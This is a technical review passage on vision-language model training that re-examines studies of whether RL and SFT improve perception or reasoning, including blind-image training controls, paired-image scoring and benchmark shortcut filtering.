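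But good reasoning also earns nothing if it starts from a bad transcription. In the simple model used earlier, where a system reads correctly with probability $p$ and reasons correctly with probability $r$, independently, the correlations are

$$\text{corr(reward, perception)} = \sqrt{\frac{r(1-p)}{1-pr}}, \qquad \text{corr(reward, reasoning)} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-r)}{1-pr}}$$

The reward correlates equally with perception and reasoning when $p = r$, and otherwise it correlates more strongly with the weaker ability. With $p = 0.2$ and $r = 0.4$, the correlation is 0.59 for perception and 0.36 for reasoning. Since the starting models had matched scores, the proposed explanation can't account for the difference by itself.

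Part of the difference may come from graph colouring, where a model that overlooks a line can still produce a valid colouring and be rewarded despite the misreading. Another part may come from judging reasoning against the model's own transcription, which they did for these correlations after rejecting that measure for their main results. A miscopied Sudoku often has no solution, so a model that misreads one will usually fail the reasoning check as well. Some of the high correlation with reasoning may therefore reflect perception.

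The proposed remedy was to add a reward for correct transcription. The table shows the share of puzzles solved at the best weight for that reward.

| Training | Graph colouring, Qwen | Graph colouring, InternVL | Sudoku, Qwen | Sudoku, InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.2% | 15.8% | 18.4% | 14.6% |
| Standard RL | 18.8% | 20.6% | 50.6% | 40.2% |
| RL with perception reward | 22.4% | 22.6% | 56.6% | 38.6% |

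Most of these differences could be due to chance. Scores from five repeats of one Sudoku run had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, so two single runs can easily differ by 3. Only Qwen's 6-point gain on Sudoku is clearly larger than that.

The effect on perception was also small. In graph colouring, weighting the transcription and answer rewards equally raised Qwen's perception score from 22.6% to 25.4% and lowered its reasoning score from 31.0% to 30.0%. If a weak reward signal were the main obstacle, a direct reward for perception should have helped more, although 100 training steps may have been too few. The evidence for a reward problem in RL is therefore weaker than that for a token problem in SFT.

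Outside such puzzles, a true transcription is rarely available. Wu and colleagues tried three substitutes:

- CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, gave scores that barely correlated with true perception (0.08 at most).
- Having the model answer again from its own transcription, without the image, gave correlations of 0.32 to 0.47 with one attempt and 0.66 to 0.71 with four.
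- Comparing the transcription with one by Gemini 3 Flash gave correlations of 0.72 to 0.96.

Qwen solved 21.0% of the graph-colouring puzzles when Gemini's transcriptions were the standard, close to the 22.4% it reached with the true transcriptions. On general visual questions, a similar reward from a larger Qwen model added 1.3 points on MathVerse and 0.9 on MMMU-Pro, but did not change the HallusionBench score.

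The finding that RL improves reasoning more than perception fits the trend Yang and colleagues reported, in which RL gains were smaller where perception had more room to improve. It also suggests that RL might still produce some of its gains when the training images are blank.

### Three scores from about 100 questions

Many current models go through SFT first and RL second. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, examined three published training recipes of this kind that share a base model and offer a version of the model from each stage. They used three scores:

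- Vision is the share of general visual questions that the model answers correctly with the image and incorrectly with a black image.
- Vision-to-reasoning is the share of visual mathematics problems that it solves both from the image and from a written description accompanied by a black image.
- Reasoning is its accuracy on mathematics problems in text.

The table shows each score for the base model, after SFT and after RL.

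| Recipe | Vision | Vision-to-reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 38 → 47 → 42 | 46 → 55 → 61 | 63 → 78 → 78 |
| MMR1 | 38 → 44 → 50 | 46 → 46 → 54 | 63 → 60 → 62 |
| ReVisual-R1 | 38 → 40 → 35 | 46 → 56 → 59 | 63 → 81 → 88 |

Average accuracy on four visual reasoning benchmarks rose at every stage, but the vision score fell after RL in two of the three recipes and rose in the other. Li and colleagues conclude that RL doesn't uniformly improve perception.

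The vision scores are too imprecise to support much more than that. The paper names its datasets but doesn't report how many questions each score is based on. Every score is a whole number, although the text problems come from a set of 500, which would allow steps of 0.2 points. Unless the researchers rounded, each score is probably based on 100 questions. If two versions of a model differ in correctness on 25 of 100 questions, chance alone gives the gap between their scores a standard deviation of about 5 points. After RL, the vision scores changed by −5, +6 and −5 points, which is consistent with no effect or a modest effect in either direction.

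SFT raised text reasoning by 15 points in one recipe and 18 in another, gains large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance. RL raised the vision-to-reasoning score by 6, 8 and 3 points. None of these smaller gains is convincing alone, but their agreement suggests a real improvement.

The vision score also has a flaw that more questions wouldn't fix. It falls when a model gets better at answering without the image. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with the image, and 15 of those correctly with a black image too, so its vision score is 45. After RL, it answers 64 correctly with the image, and 24 of those with a black image too. Its vision score drops to 40, although it may see just as well as before. The vision-to-reasoning score has a similar problem, since a model can raise it just by getting better at mathematics.

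### Swapping and freezing layers

Li and colleagues also looked for where RL changes the model. They began with the base model, which has 28 language-model layers. To locate perception, they replaced the visual tokens at one layer at a time with those of a nearly identical image, such as one with a different number of objects, and checked whether the answer changed. To locate reasoning, they skipped one layer at a time while the model solved text problems. Recognising objects depended mostly on the early layers, while reading text, counting and locating objects depended mostly on the early and middle layers. Reasoning depended mostly on the late layers. They note that this agrees with *Bring Reason to Vision* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of perception and reasoning that used model merging.

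They then built hybrids by copying one or two thirds of the layers (early, middle or late) from the RL model into the SFT model. Copying the middle and late thirds raised the vision-to-reasoning score by 4, 5 and 3 points in the three recipes, and the text reasoning score by 3, 1 and 4. They conclude that the useful changes from RL are in these layers and can transfer to another model.

The other hybrids weaken this conclusion. Of the 18 hybrids, six per recipe, 15 had a higher vision-to-reasoning score than the SFT model and two matched it, so copying almost any part of the RL model seems to help. In MMR1, copying only the early third raised text reasoning from 60 to 79, well above the 62 of the complete RL model. That jump is larger than chance would normally produce on 100 questions, and it is hard to explain if the gains from RL lie in the later layers.

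A further experiment repeated RL with one third of the layers frozen.

| Model | Vision | Vision-to-reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 34 | 21 | 26 |
| Full RL | 33 | 29 | 34 |
| RL, early layers frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 |
| RL, middle layers frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 |
| RL, late layers frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 |

With the late layers frozen, the model kept all 8 points of the gain from RL in text reasoning and 6 of the 8 points in vision-to-reasoning, which contradicts Li and colleagues' claim that freezing these layers eliminates the improvements. The largest loss came from freezing the middle layers, which left the vision score 8 points below full RL. These scores aren't comparable with those in the previous table, where what appears to be the same SFT model scored 78 on text reasoning instead of 26.

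In all three recipes, however, the written reasoning tokens attended more to visual tokens in the middle and late layers after RL. This suggests that RL changes how a model uses the image while it reasons, but more attention to the image doesn't guarantee that the model reads it more accurately.

### Does RL make a model see better than SFT does?

*RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. Song, Yun and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on the same 20,000 examples, each with an image, a question, a preferred response and a rejected one. One copy learned to write the preferred response by SFT. The other learned by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO doesn't check whether answers are correct, so the researchers also compared SFT with GRPO, using Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

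| Test | SFT | GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in images and charts | 69.0 | 73.3 | +4.3 |
| Vision-centred questions | 58.0 | 61.4 | +3.4 |
| Knowledge questions | 55.0 | 56.7 | +1.7 |
| ImageNet, vision encoder only | 52.0 | 53.9 | +1.9 |

For the last row, they separated the vision encoder from the model and trained a simple classifier on the encoder's features, so the gain couldn't have come from the language model.

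They also ran a modern version of the feature swaps from the detector era. They trained an encoder as part of one VLM, froze it, and connected it to a language model that had not been trained with it. The table gives average scores on 16 benchmarks for three encoders.

| Encoder | Original | After supervised training only | With DPO as the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 1 (400 million parameters) | 50.9 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
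| SigLIP 2 (400 million) | 52.4 | 54.6 | 55.6 |
| SigLIP 2 (1 billion) | 53.9 | 55.4 | 56.7 |

Training an encoder together with a language model can therefore improve the encoder itself. In each case, more than half of the gain came from supervised training on about 3 million examples, and DPO added 1.0 to 1.3 points.

These results are compatible with the puzzle experiments because the studies make different comparisons. Suppose that SFT raises perception by 1 point and reasoning by 10, while RL raises them by 3 and 12. RL then improves perception more than SFT does, as Song and colleagues found, and it improves reasoning more than perception, as Wu and colleagues found. Li and colleagues made a third comparison, measuring what RL adds to a model that has already had SFT.

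The type of reward probably matters too, since RL may improve whichever ability its reward requires most. The GRPO comparison used training code for drawing boxes around objects, so a correct answer depends directly on perception. In Sudoku, the reward also depends on a long derivation.

DPO's advantage over SFT may also come partly from SFT lowering the model's performance. When 80% of the training examples were long or in an unfamiliar format, the average score after SFT was 53.2, compared with 62.2 on the ordinary mixture, while DPO's scores stayed stable. On MMLU, a text-only exam of general knowledge, a small model scored 34.7% after SFT and 46.8% after DPO. Better perception can't explain that 12-point lead, which is far larger than DPO's 1.9-point average lead on the image benchmarks. Song and colleagues suggest that the training data overlapped with MMLU's subjects, but both copies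 of the model trained on the same examples.

The data also favoured DPO, because the examples came from a set built for it and DPO learned from two responses per question. With only short preferred responses, DPO's lead over SFT fell from 1.9 to 0.8 points when the VLM's language model had 1.5 billion parameters, and from 1.7 to 0.5 when it had 3 billion. DPO remained ahead overall, and *On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks* likewise reports that RL generally beats SFT on visual tasks.

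### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Post-training often teaches models to reason at greater length, which can hurt perception. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, interrupted three trained VLMs at various points in their reasoning and made them answer immediately. Accuracy first rose as the reasoning got longer, then levelled off and sometimes fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, accuracy ended more than 2 points below its peak, which erased most of the benefit of reasoning.

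In one example, a model had to count the white cats in a photograph that showed four. It listed them one by one, added a kitten supposedly hidden beneath the others, and answered five. When the researchers stopped it after it had described two cats, it answered four.

GPT-5 classified 55% of the errors made by Vision-R1, one of these models, as perceptual and 33% as logical. Answering early would have corrected about 59% of the perceptual errors, which amounts to 32% of all errors. Tian's slides for *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* give similar figures from a different judge and add that answering early corrected 42% of all errors.

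These shares overstate the harm done by long reasoning. An error counts as corrected if the model answers correctly at any of several stopping points, so many lucky guesses could count, and Tian and colleagues themselves call the measure loose. It also leaves out the right answers that stopping early would make wrong. Vision-R1 gets about 39% of MMStar questions wrong, so correcting 42% of its errors would add about 16 points, while stopping at the best average length would add only about 2.

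They attribute the decline to "visual forgetting", because the share of attention that goes to visual tokens falls steadily as the reasoning continues. Some of that fall happens simply because the text gets longer. With 1,000 visual tokens and 200 text tokens, evenly spread attention gives the image 83%. After another 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it gives the image 45%, even without any forgetting. The fall in attention is also consistent with the finding that RL increases attention to the image, because that finding compares two models, not the beginning and end of one response.

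The better evidence comes from showing the image again. Reinserting it at four points in the reasoning raised accuracy about 1.5 points above that of ordinary reasoning. Inserting a reminder such as "I need to see the image" helped less. The result suggests that the models were underusing the image late in their reasoning, although a second look might help even a model that could still fully use the first look.

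Tian and colleagues then added a remedy to RL. GPT-5 wrote true and false claims about each training image without seeing the question. During training, the model had to judge such claims at 20 random points in its reasoning and earned a small extra reward for judging them correctly, but only if its final answer was also right. This condition keeps the model from earning the reward with trivially short reasoning. Later checks counted more, with one at the very end weighted about 4.5 times as much as one at the start.

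The resulting 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.1% on six mathematical benchmarks and 63.1% on four general ones, compared with 49.1% and 59.9% for Vision-R1. Its accuracy also kept rising with the length of its reasoning instead of falling near the end. The two models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward. Tests that varied the reward within the same setup are more informative. Average accuracy rose as the number of checks increased from 0 to 20, which could mean only that practice in judging claims improves perception in general. But accuracy was also higher when later checks counted more than when all counted equally, as one would expect if the models tend to make less use of the image late in their reasoning.

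## Can a model improve on visual questions by training without images?

RL rewards a correct final answer however the model reached it, so a rising score doesn't show whether the model learned anything from the training images. Ye and colleagues tested this by removing the images during training and restoring them for the test. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, under four conditions. They kept the vision encoder frozen, so training changed only the language model. Depending on the condition, each question came with the real diagram, a text description of the diagram written without reference to the question, no image, or a blank grey canvas. The questions, reward and number of training steps were the same in all four. The table gives averages over three runs.

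| Training input | Score with real diagrams | Gain | Score without diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.5% | | 6.8% |
| Real diagram | 41.3% | +23.8 | 10.4% |
| Text description | 34.6% | +17.1 | 10.5% |
| No image | 31.2% | +13.7 | 11.2% |
| Grey canvas | 30.0% | +12.5 | 10.0% |

Training on grey canvases produced about half the gain from training on real diagrams. For the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained once on each, the share was 78%, with a plausible range of 64% to 92%.

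The last column shows that these gains nearly vanish when the test has no diagrams. A model can therefore learn something without images that only helps when it has the image at test time. Suppose a diagram shows a right-angled triangle with short sides of 6 and 8, and the question asks for the longest side. Training without diagrams can make the model more likely to use Pythagoras' theorem, do the arithmetic correctly and commit to one answer, but the model still needs the diagram to get the 6 and the 8. In the $p \times r$ model used earlier, training without images raises $r$, the chance of deriving the answer. When the test has no images, $p$ is close to zero on most questions, so a higher $r$ barely raises accuracy.

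The model can learn without seeing the images because it sometimes solves the problems anyway. With a grey canvas in place of each image, the untrained 3B model solved 9.0% of the test problems, either by luck or because the text contained enough information. GRPO then reinforces the correct solutions, including those that started from an invented diagram.

Some of the gain from blind training might come from practice in giving a usable answer, since the untrained model gave no usable answer on 104 of the 601 test questions. But on the other 497, grey-canvas training still recovered 51% of the real-image gain.

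### Other groups and other training sets

Zhang, Peng and colleagues had already run a similar control on three training sets in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026). The table gives the gains in average score on four visual mathematics benchmarks, all tested with real images. MMR1-V0 is a mixed set of visual mathematics problems.

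| Training set | 3B, real images | 3B, blank images | 7B, real images | 7B, blank images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | +5.0 | +2.5 | +2.6 | +2.3 |
| MMR1-V0 | +8.5 | +7.1 | +4.4 | +3.9 |
| CLEVR | +3.5 | +2.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 |

On Geometry3K, training with blank images achieved 50% of the gain from training with real images for the smaller model and 86% for the larger. Ye and colleagues found similar percentages, 52% and 78%, on a different test. The gains at 7B are so small that the percentages are unstable, but blind training raised the average in all six comparisons.

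The 3B model gained 2.6 points when trained on the images without the questions' text, about as much as when trained on the text with blank images. Much of the improvement may therefore come from general practice in solving problems, which either the images or the text can provide.

In *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used another model to select physics problems that need their image, then trained Qwen3-VL-4B on them with either the real images or, as a control, black ones. Their test presents each problem in several versions, ranging from one entirely in text to one entirely in a single picture.

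| Qwen3-VL-4B | Everything in text | Everything in the picture | Picture score ÷ text score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9% | 6.4% | 0.65 |
| RL with real images | 18.3% | 10.8% | 0.59 |
| RL with black images | 20.9% | 13.0% | 0.62 |

Xiang and colleagues stress that the gap between text and picture scores widened from 3.5 points to 7.5 after training with real images and to 7.9 after training with black ones. But if the score is $r$ on the text version and $p \times r$ on the picture version, the gap grows with $r$ even when perception, $p$, stays the same. The ratio in the last column estimates $p$, and it barely changed. Both kinds of training seem to have improved the model's physics and left its reading of pictures roughly where it was.

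The researchers then deleted part of the text as well as blacking out the images. With a quarter of the text gone, the 4B model's best gain on MathVerse was still about 27 points. With all of it gone, the gain was almost zero. So the model learned from cues in the remaining text, such as answer options and familiar types of problem. But normal training, with real images, was clearly better for this model on two physics benchmarks, PhyX and OlympiadBench.

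Medical studies have also found gains from training without images, but with weaker controls. In *MedVLThinker*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by RL on text-only medical questions. Its average on six medical image benchmarks rose from 53.5% to 54.9%, more than it did after RL on questions with images. But the text-only questions came from medical exams, while GPT-3.5 had written the image questions from figures and captions, so question quality may matter more than the presence of images. *X-Reasoner* (2025) also improved on medical image benchmarks after further training on medical text alone.

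Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested the models that Huang and colleagues had released, replacing the test images with others from the same benchmark. The untrained model changed its answer on 48.2% of 400 questions, the text-trained model on 50.0%, and the image-trained model on 39.8%. Training with images seems to have made the answers depend less on the image. The image-trained model might also have changed its answer less often simply because its answers vary less when it is uncertain.

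All the blind-trained models in the three matched studies are Qwen models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which some Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. Part of the gain from blind training may therefore be specific to Qwen, and other model families or much larger models could behave differently.

### Scoring pairs of images

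To find out which visual skills training improves, Ye and colleagues needed a score that a model can't earn from the question alone. They generated pairs of images that share a question but differ in one fact, so that the right answers differ. In one plot, the point K8 lies at (−1, −1), and in its twin it lies at (6, −1). The question is "What is the x-coordinate of point K8?" A model earns credit only if it answers both correctly:

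$$\text{pair accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} C_{j,a}\,C_{j,b}$$

Here $C_{j,a}$ is 1 if the model is right on the first image of pair $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $C_{j,b}$ is defined the same way for the second image. As with the balanced pairs in VQA v2, a model that ignores the image gets at least one of the two wrong, but here that makes its score zero. This holds only if the model always gives the same answer to the same input, because a model that samples its answers could get both right by luck. The score is also strict. A model that answers correctly on each image 80% of the time, independently, scores only 64%.

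### Reading, finding and discovering

They distinguish three levels of task by how much the model is told about its target:

- In cued readout, an arrow marks K8 and the model reads its coordinate.
- In find-and-bind, the question names K8 but nothing marks it, so the model must locate it first.
- In discovery, the question gives only a relation ("Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?"), so the model must work out which point it needs, locate it and read it.

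The table shows how far ordinary training moved the 3B model on each, always with real images at test.

| Task | Before training | Real images | No image | Grey canvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cued readout | 32.0% | +14.3 | +10.8 | +13.8 |
| Find-and-bind | 45.5% | +1.8 | −1.3 | −2.8 |
| Discovery, 20 points | 24.5% | +8.5 | +7.3 | +7.0 |

The first two rows give pair accuracy after training on Geometry3K. The third gives accuracy on individual questions after training on ViRL39K, a larger public set of visual questions.

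The model's ability to read a marked value improved by almost the same amount whether it trained on diagrams or grey canvases. Reading a marked value is a perception task by most definitions, yet the model improved at it without any visual practice and with a frozen vision encoder. A gain on a perception test is therefore weak evidence of better perception. Performance at finding a named point hardly changed, and the 1.8-point gain with real images is well within the 5-point band set in advance as no meaningful change. The 7B model did slightly better, gaining 3.5 points on find-and-bind with real images and 1.2 with grey canvases.

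### A long run that lost ground

They also trained the 3B model for 400 steps instead of 100, with real images throughout and a trainable vision encoder. Two runs gave similar results.

| Training steps | Geometry3K, run 1 | Geometry3K, run 2 | Find-and-bind, run 1 | Find-and-bind, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| 100 | 43.1% | 42.8% | 47.7% | 46.5% |
| 200 | 48.3% | 49.6% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
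| 400 | 43.6% | 45.3% | 40.7% | 41.3% |

By the end of the longer runs, the benchmark score was still far higher than at the start, but the model's ability to find a named point had dropped 4 to 5 points below the untrained model's. These runs also used a different selection of problems and a different reward from the shorter ones, so the experiment doesn't show which change caused the drop.

The three shorter grey-canvas runs each failed 45 to 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved, and they mostly failed the same ones. On 40 individual images that all three got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 39 times. In 14 of these cases, they answered 1 when the correct value was −1. One possible reason, which the study doesn't test, is that geometry problems usually ask for lengths and angles, which are positive, so training on them may teach a model to drop minus signs. That would be a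 problem with how the model answers rather than with its perception, and it could also explain some of the decline in the long runs.

### Training on questions that need the image

Ye and colleagues then built training questions that a model can rarely answer correctly without the images. They drew two versions of each of 720 coordinate scenes with 8 or 12 labelled points, and asked a discovery question and a simpler one ("Which labeled point has the smallest y-coordinate?") about each image. Without the images, the untrained 7B model was right in 133 of 46,080 attempts, or 0.3%. They trained with ordinary GRPO, giving half the reward for a correct answer and half for the right format.

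On new scenes with 20 points, more than any in training, discovery accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. On the same scenes, accuracy also rose on skills that were not trained, from 61.0% to 89.0% for cued readout and from 62.0% to 95.0% for find-and-bind.

Two grey-canvas controls separate using images from learning from them:

- Replacing the test images with grey canvases cut discovery to 0 of 200 correct. The exact zero is partly an accident, because the model always answered "0", which was not among the 14 possible coordinates, and a lucky guesser would have scored about 7%.
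- Replacing the training images with grey canvases left discovery at 38.5% after 30 steps, slightly below the untrained model, even with real images at test. Over four runs, training on real images led by 35 points on average, and the lead never fell below 33.

The model trained on grey images was almost never right, so it received almost no reward for correct answers and had little to learn from. This makes the result of the training control less surprising. On Geometry3K, training without images did produce some reward, and the model improved.

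A third control avoids this problem. The researchers kept every training image but added a description that a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote without seeing the question. From the descriptions alone, the untrained 7B model could answer 58% of the discovery questions about 8-point scenes and 44.5% of those about 12-point scenes. When trained with the descriptions, the model received as much reward as before, with 97–99% of answers correct by step 30. But when tested with the image alone, its discovery accuracy on 20-point scenes rose by only 12.0 percentage points, compared with 32.3 after training without descriptions. The model had the images and the reward in both cases, but it learned much less when it could often read the answer instead of looking for it. This is the study's best evidence that the skill RL improves depends on what the task requires, not just on what the input contains.

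The vision encoder was frozen in these runs, so the model received the same visual tokens before and after training. It must have become better at using them, which fits the earlier finding by Fu, Bonnen and colleagues that VLMs often fail to use information their encoders supply.

### How far the result reaches

Training only on coordinate scenes lowered the model's accuracy on held-out ordinary ViRL39K questions from 50.9% to 41.9%, mostly on multiple-choice items. Mixing one third coordinate scenes with two thirds ordinary questions avoided this drop (51.9%) and still raised discovery by 27.5 points, compared with 33.0 for the full coordinate set. Each mixture was trained only once.

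The gains also transferred narrowly. The trained model improved by 18 points on separately built coordinate plots with named points, but by no more than about 5 points on a test of marked values in another plot format. A second constructed training set with three question templates improved cued readout but not find-and-bind, so building questions around images doesn't guarantee that a model learns to find things in them. No other group appears to have repeated the coordinate experiment. It also doesn't cover photographs, where it is much harder to ensure that a question can't be answered without the image. *VisNec* (2026) partly addresses this problem for supervised training by selecting examples according to how much the image contributes.

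The nearest independent evidence comes from games. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B in four simulated environments, including a maze and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They then asked it simple questions about the pictures, such as how many boxes there were. RL raised accuracy by up to about 11 points, while supervised training on expert play did not improve it.

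To locate the change, the researchers trained small classifiers to predict the answers from the model's internal activations. In the maze task, classifiers on the vision encoder's output stayed at 66–69% accuracy throughout, while those on a middle layer of the language model rose from 81% to 92%. Increasing the untrained model's attention to the visual tokens reproduced part of the gain.

These games are hard to win without seeing the board, so the result fits the idea that RL improves a model's use of images when the reward depends on using them. But Zhang, Liao and colleagues compared RL only with supervised training, not with RL on the same games without images, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the images.

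## What must be reported before a gain can be credited to reasoning?

Training on blank images can raise a model's score on diagram problems. It can also raise the score on a test of reading marked values, with the vision encoder frozen. A higher score on a benchmark labelled "visual reasoning" is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning. Reporting four control scores makes the evidence much stronger, and each one prevents a particular mistake.

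- The blind score, corrected for chance, prevents better guessing from passing as better reasoning. Testers shouldn't warn the model that the image is missing, because GPT-5.1 answered fewer questions correctly when warned.
- Accuracy on paired images, which share a question but have different answers, prevents a low blind score from passing as proof that the model reads details. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports a benchmark on which accuracy hardly changed after the removal of 75% of the visual tokens, so a coarse impression of the image was enough.
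- Accuracy with the true scene content supplied prevents better reading of the image from passing as better reasoning.
- Accuracy on reasoning problems in plain text, taken from outside the benchmark, prevents familiarity with the benchmark's question patterns from passing as general reasoning.

Researchers need all four scores for both the old and new models. The new model's scores alone show only what limits it now, which can be very different from what improved.

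### A six-point gain read four ways

Suppose a new model raises accuracy on a benchmark of four-option questions from the old model's 60% to 66%. Without images, the old model scores 40%. Chance is 25%, so its blind score corrected for chance is (40 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 20%. The table gives the old model's control scores and four invented sets of scores for the new one.

| Control score | Old model | New model, better reasoning | New model, better perception | New model, better shortcuts | New model, both abilities better |
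|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, corrected for chance | 20% | 20% | 20% | 28% | 20% |
| Both images of a pair right | 42% | 49% | 50% | 42% | 49% |
| True scene supplied | 75% | 83% | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| Reasoning in text only | 70% | 77% | 70% | 70% | 74% |

In the $p \times r$ model used earlier, accuracy with the true scene estimates $r$ (reasoning), and the benchmark score divided by that accuracy estimates $p$ (perception). For the old model, this gives $p$ = 60/75 = 0.80.

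In the "better reasoning" column, $p$ is still about 0.80 (66/83), so the whole gain comes from $r$. In the "better perception" column, $r$ stays at 0.75 and $p$ rises to 0.88.

The "better shortcuts" column is the easiest to misread. Accuracy with the true scene rises by 5 points because knowing which answers are common also helps a model that is given the scene in writing. An experimenter who ran only that test would credit reasoning with four of the six points, since 0.80 × 80 = 64. The other controls contradict this, because the blind score rose while accuracy on pairs and text problems did not.

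When both abilities improve, $p$ rises to about 0.84 and $r$ to 0.79. Perception accounts for 2.7 points of the gain and reasoning for 3.3 if we count perception first, or 2.8 and 3.2 if we count reasoning first. The order hardly matters here because the interaction is tiny.

Real controls will rarely agree this neatly, and small benchmarks are too noisy to divide a gain this finely. With 500 questions and independent errors, the gap between two models has a standard deviation of about 3 points from chance. A 6-point gain is then barely distinguishable from zero, and a 3-point share of it is not. Halving the noise takes 2,000 questions. Publishing each model's answer to every question also helps, because two models that fail on mostly the same questions can be compared much more precisely.

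### A fine-tuned model that gained almost as much blind

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, give an example of why both models need a blind score. They fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions that used the templates of VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about videos of indoor scenes, but covered different scenes.

The model's score rose 20.4 points with the videos, from 36.7 to 57.1, and 18.8 points without them, from 25.9 to 44.7. This doesn't prove that only 1.6 points came from vision, because the model may still use the video on questions that it could also guess. But reporting only the 20.4-point gain would be misleading, because it looks like much better spatial understanding.

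The templates left strong patterns in the answers. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In another benchmark, CV-Bench, some questions ask which of two objects is closer, and books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that involve them.

### Training on the test set

An ordinary blind test measures what a model can already answer without images. To measure what a model could learn to answer without them, Brown and colleagues train a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the test set itself. They split the questions into five parts, train on the wording and answers of four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once.

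Each score is the average probability the model gives to the right option, with partial credit for numerical answers. The table compares these scores with the same model's scores before training.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the other parts |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

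The blind test alone would have missed some of this. The untrained model scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2 on MMStar, both close to chance. Training then added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions but only 5.4 on MMStar.

The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. On MMMU, training added nothing by this measure (and 5.4 points by plain accuracy), yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, probably by using knowledge it already had. A search for patterns in the test set can't detect that knowledge, so designers need both tests. A small gain from training is also only a lower limit, since a stronger model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed.

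Brown and colleagues then tried to repair VSI-Bench. Hand-written filters removed 2,768 of its 5,130 questions, mostly ones whose answers could be guessed from answer statistics. The fine-tuned model's score without videos fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with videos fell from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap between them widened from 12.4 points to 16.7. The widening depended on which questions were removed, since removing the same number at random left the gap at 12.4.

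Filtering only partly fixed the benchmark. On the remaining questions, fine-tuning still raised the score by 11.7 points without the videos, compared with 17.4 with them. Filtering also changed what the benchmark measures, because it removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues didn't repeat the test-set training on the smaller benchmark, and they advise against replacing the original with it.

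### Why a filter ages

MMMU-Pro used a simpler repair, removing the MMMU questions that text-only language models answered correctly. This lowered blind scores, but Asadi and colleagues found that three later models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, each still answered between 772 and 858 of the 1,730 questions correctly without images.

Such a filter also distorts comparisons over time, because it removes the questions that the filtering models could guess but not those that only later models can guess. Suppose an older and a newer model are equally good. Each reads half of all images correctly and can answer 300 of 1,000 questions from the wording alone, and 150 of these questions are the same for both. Both models score 65% on the full benchmark.

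Now the designers remove the 300 questions that the older model answered blind. On the other 700, the older model scores 50%. The newer model answers 150 of them from the wording alone and reads half of the other 550 images correctly, so it scores 425/700, or 61%. It appears to be 11 points better, although it reads images no better than the older model. Removing every question that either model can answer blind would leave 550, on which both score 50%.

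Asadi and colleagues take this last approach in their proposed method, B-Clean. They run every model under comparison without images and remove each question that at least one model answers correctly. Only about a quarter of the questions remained on each of three benchmarks. The table shows the effect on the gain from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | Gemini 2.5 Pro, all → kept | Gemini 3 Pro, all → kept | Gain on all questions | Gain on kept questions |
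|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% | 13.0 | 4.6 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% | 5.3 | 1.1 |

After filtering, the gain on MedXpertQA-MM remained, but most of the gain on MMMU-Pro disappeared, and with 428 questions the remaining 4.6 points could easily be chance. The gain on the removed MMMU-Pro questions works out to about 16 points. Better guessing probably didn't cause it, because Gemini 3 Pro's blind score on MMMU-Pro was lower than its predecessor's. The model may have improved most on questions where the wording and the image each supply part of the answer, which is the kind of question this filter tends to remove.

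The models' ranking also changed on two of the three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8 points on all of MMMU-Pro but trailed it by 1.1 points on the kept questions. Asadi and colleagues take such changes as a sign that answers found without the images had inflated the original rankings. The new order is uncertain because 1.1 points is about five questions, but the loss of an 8-point lead is harder to attribute to chance.

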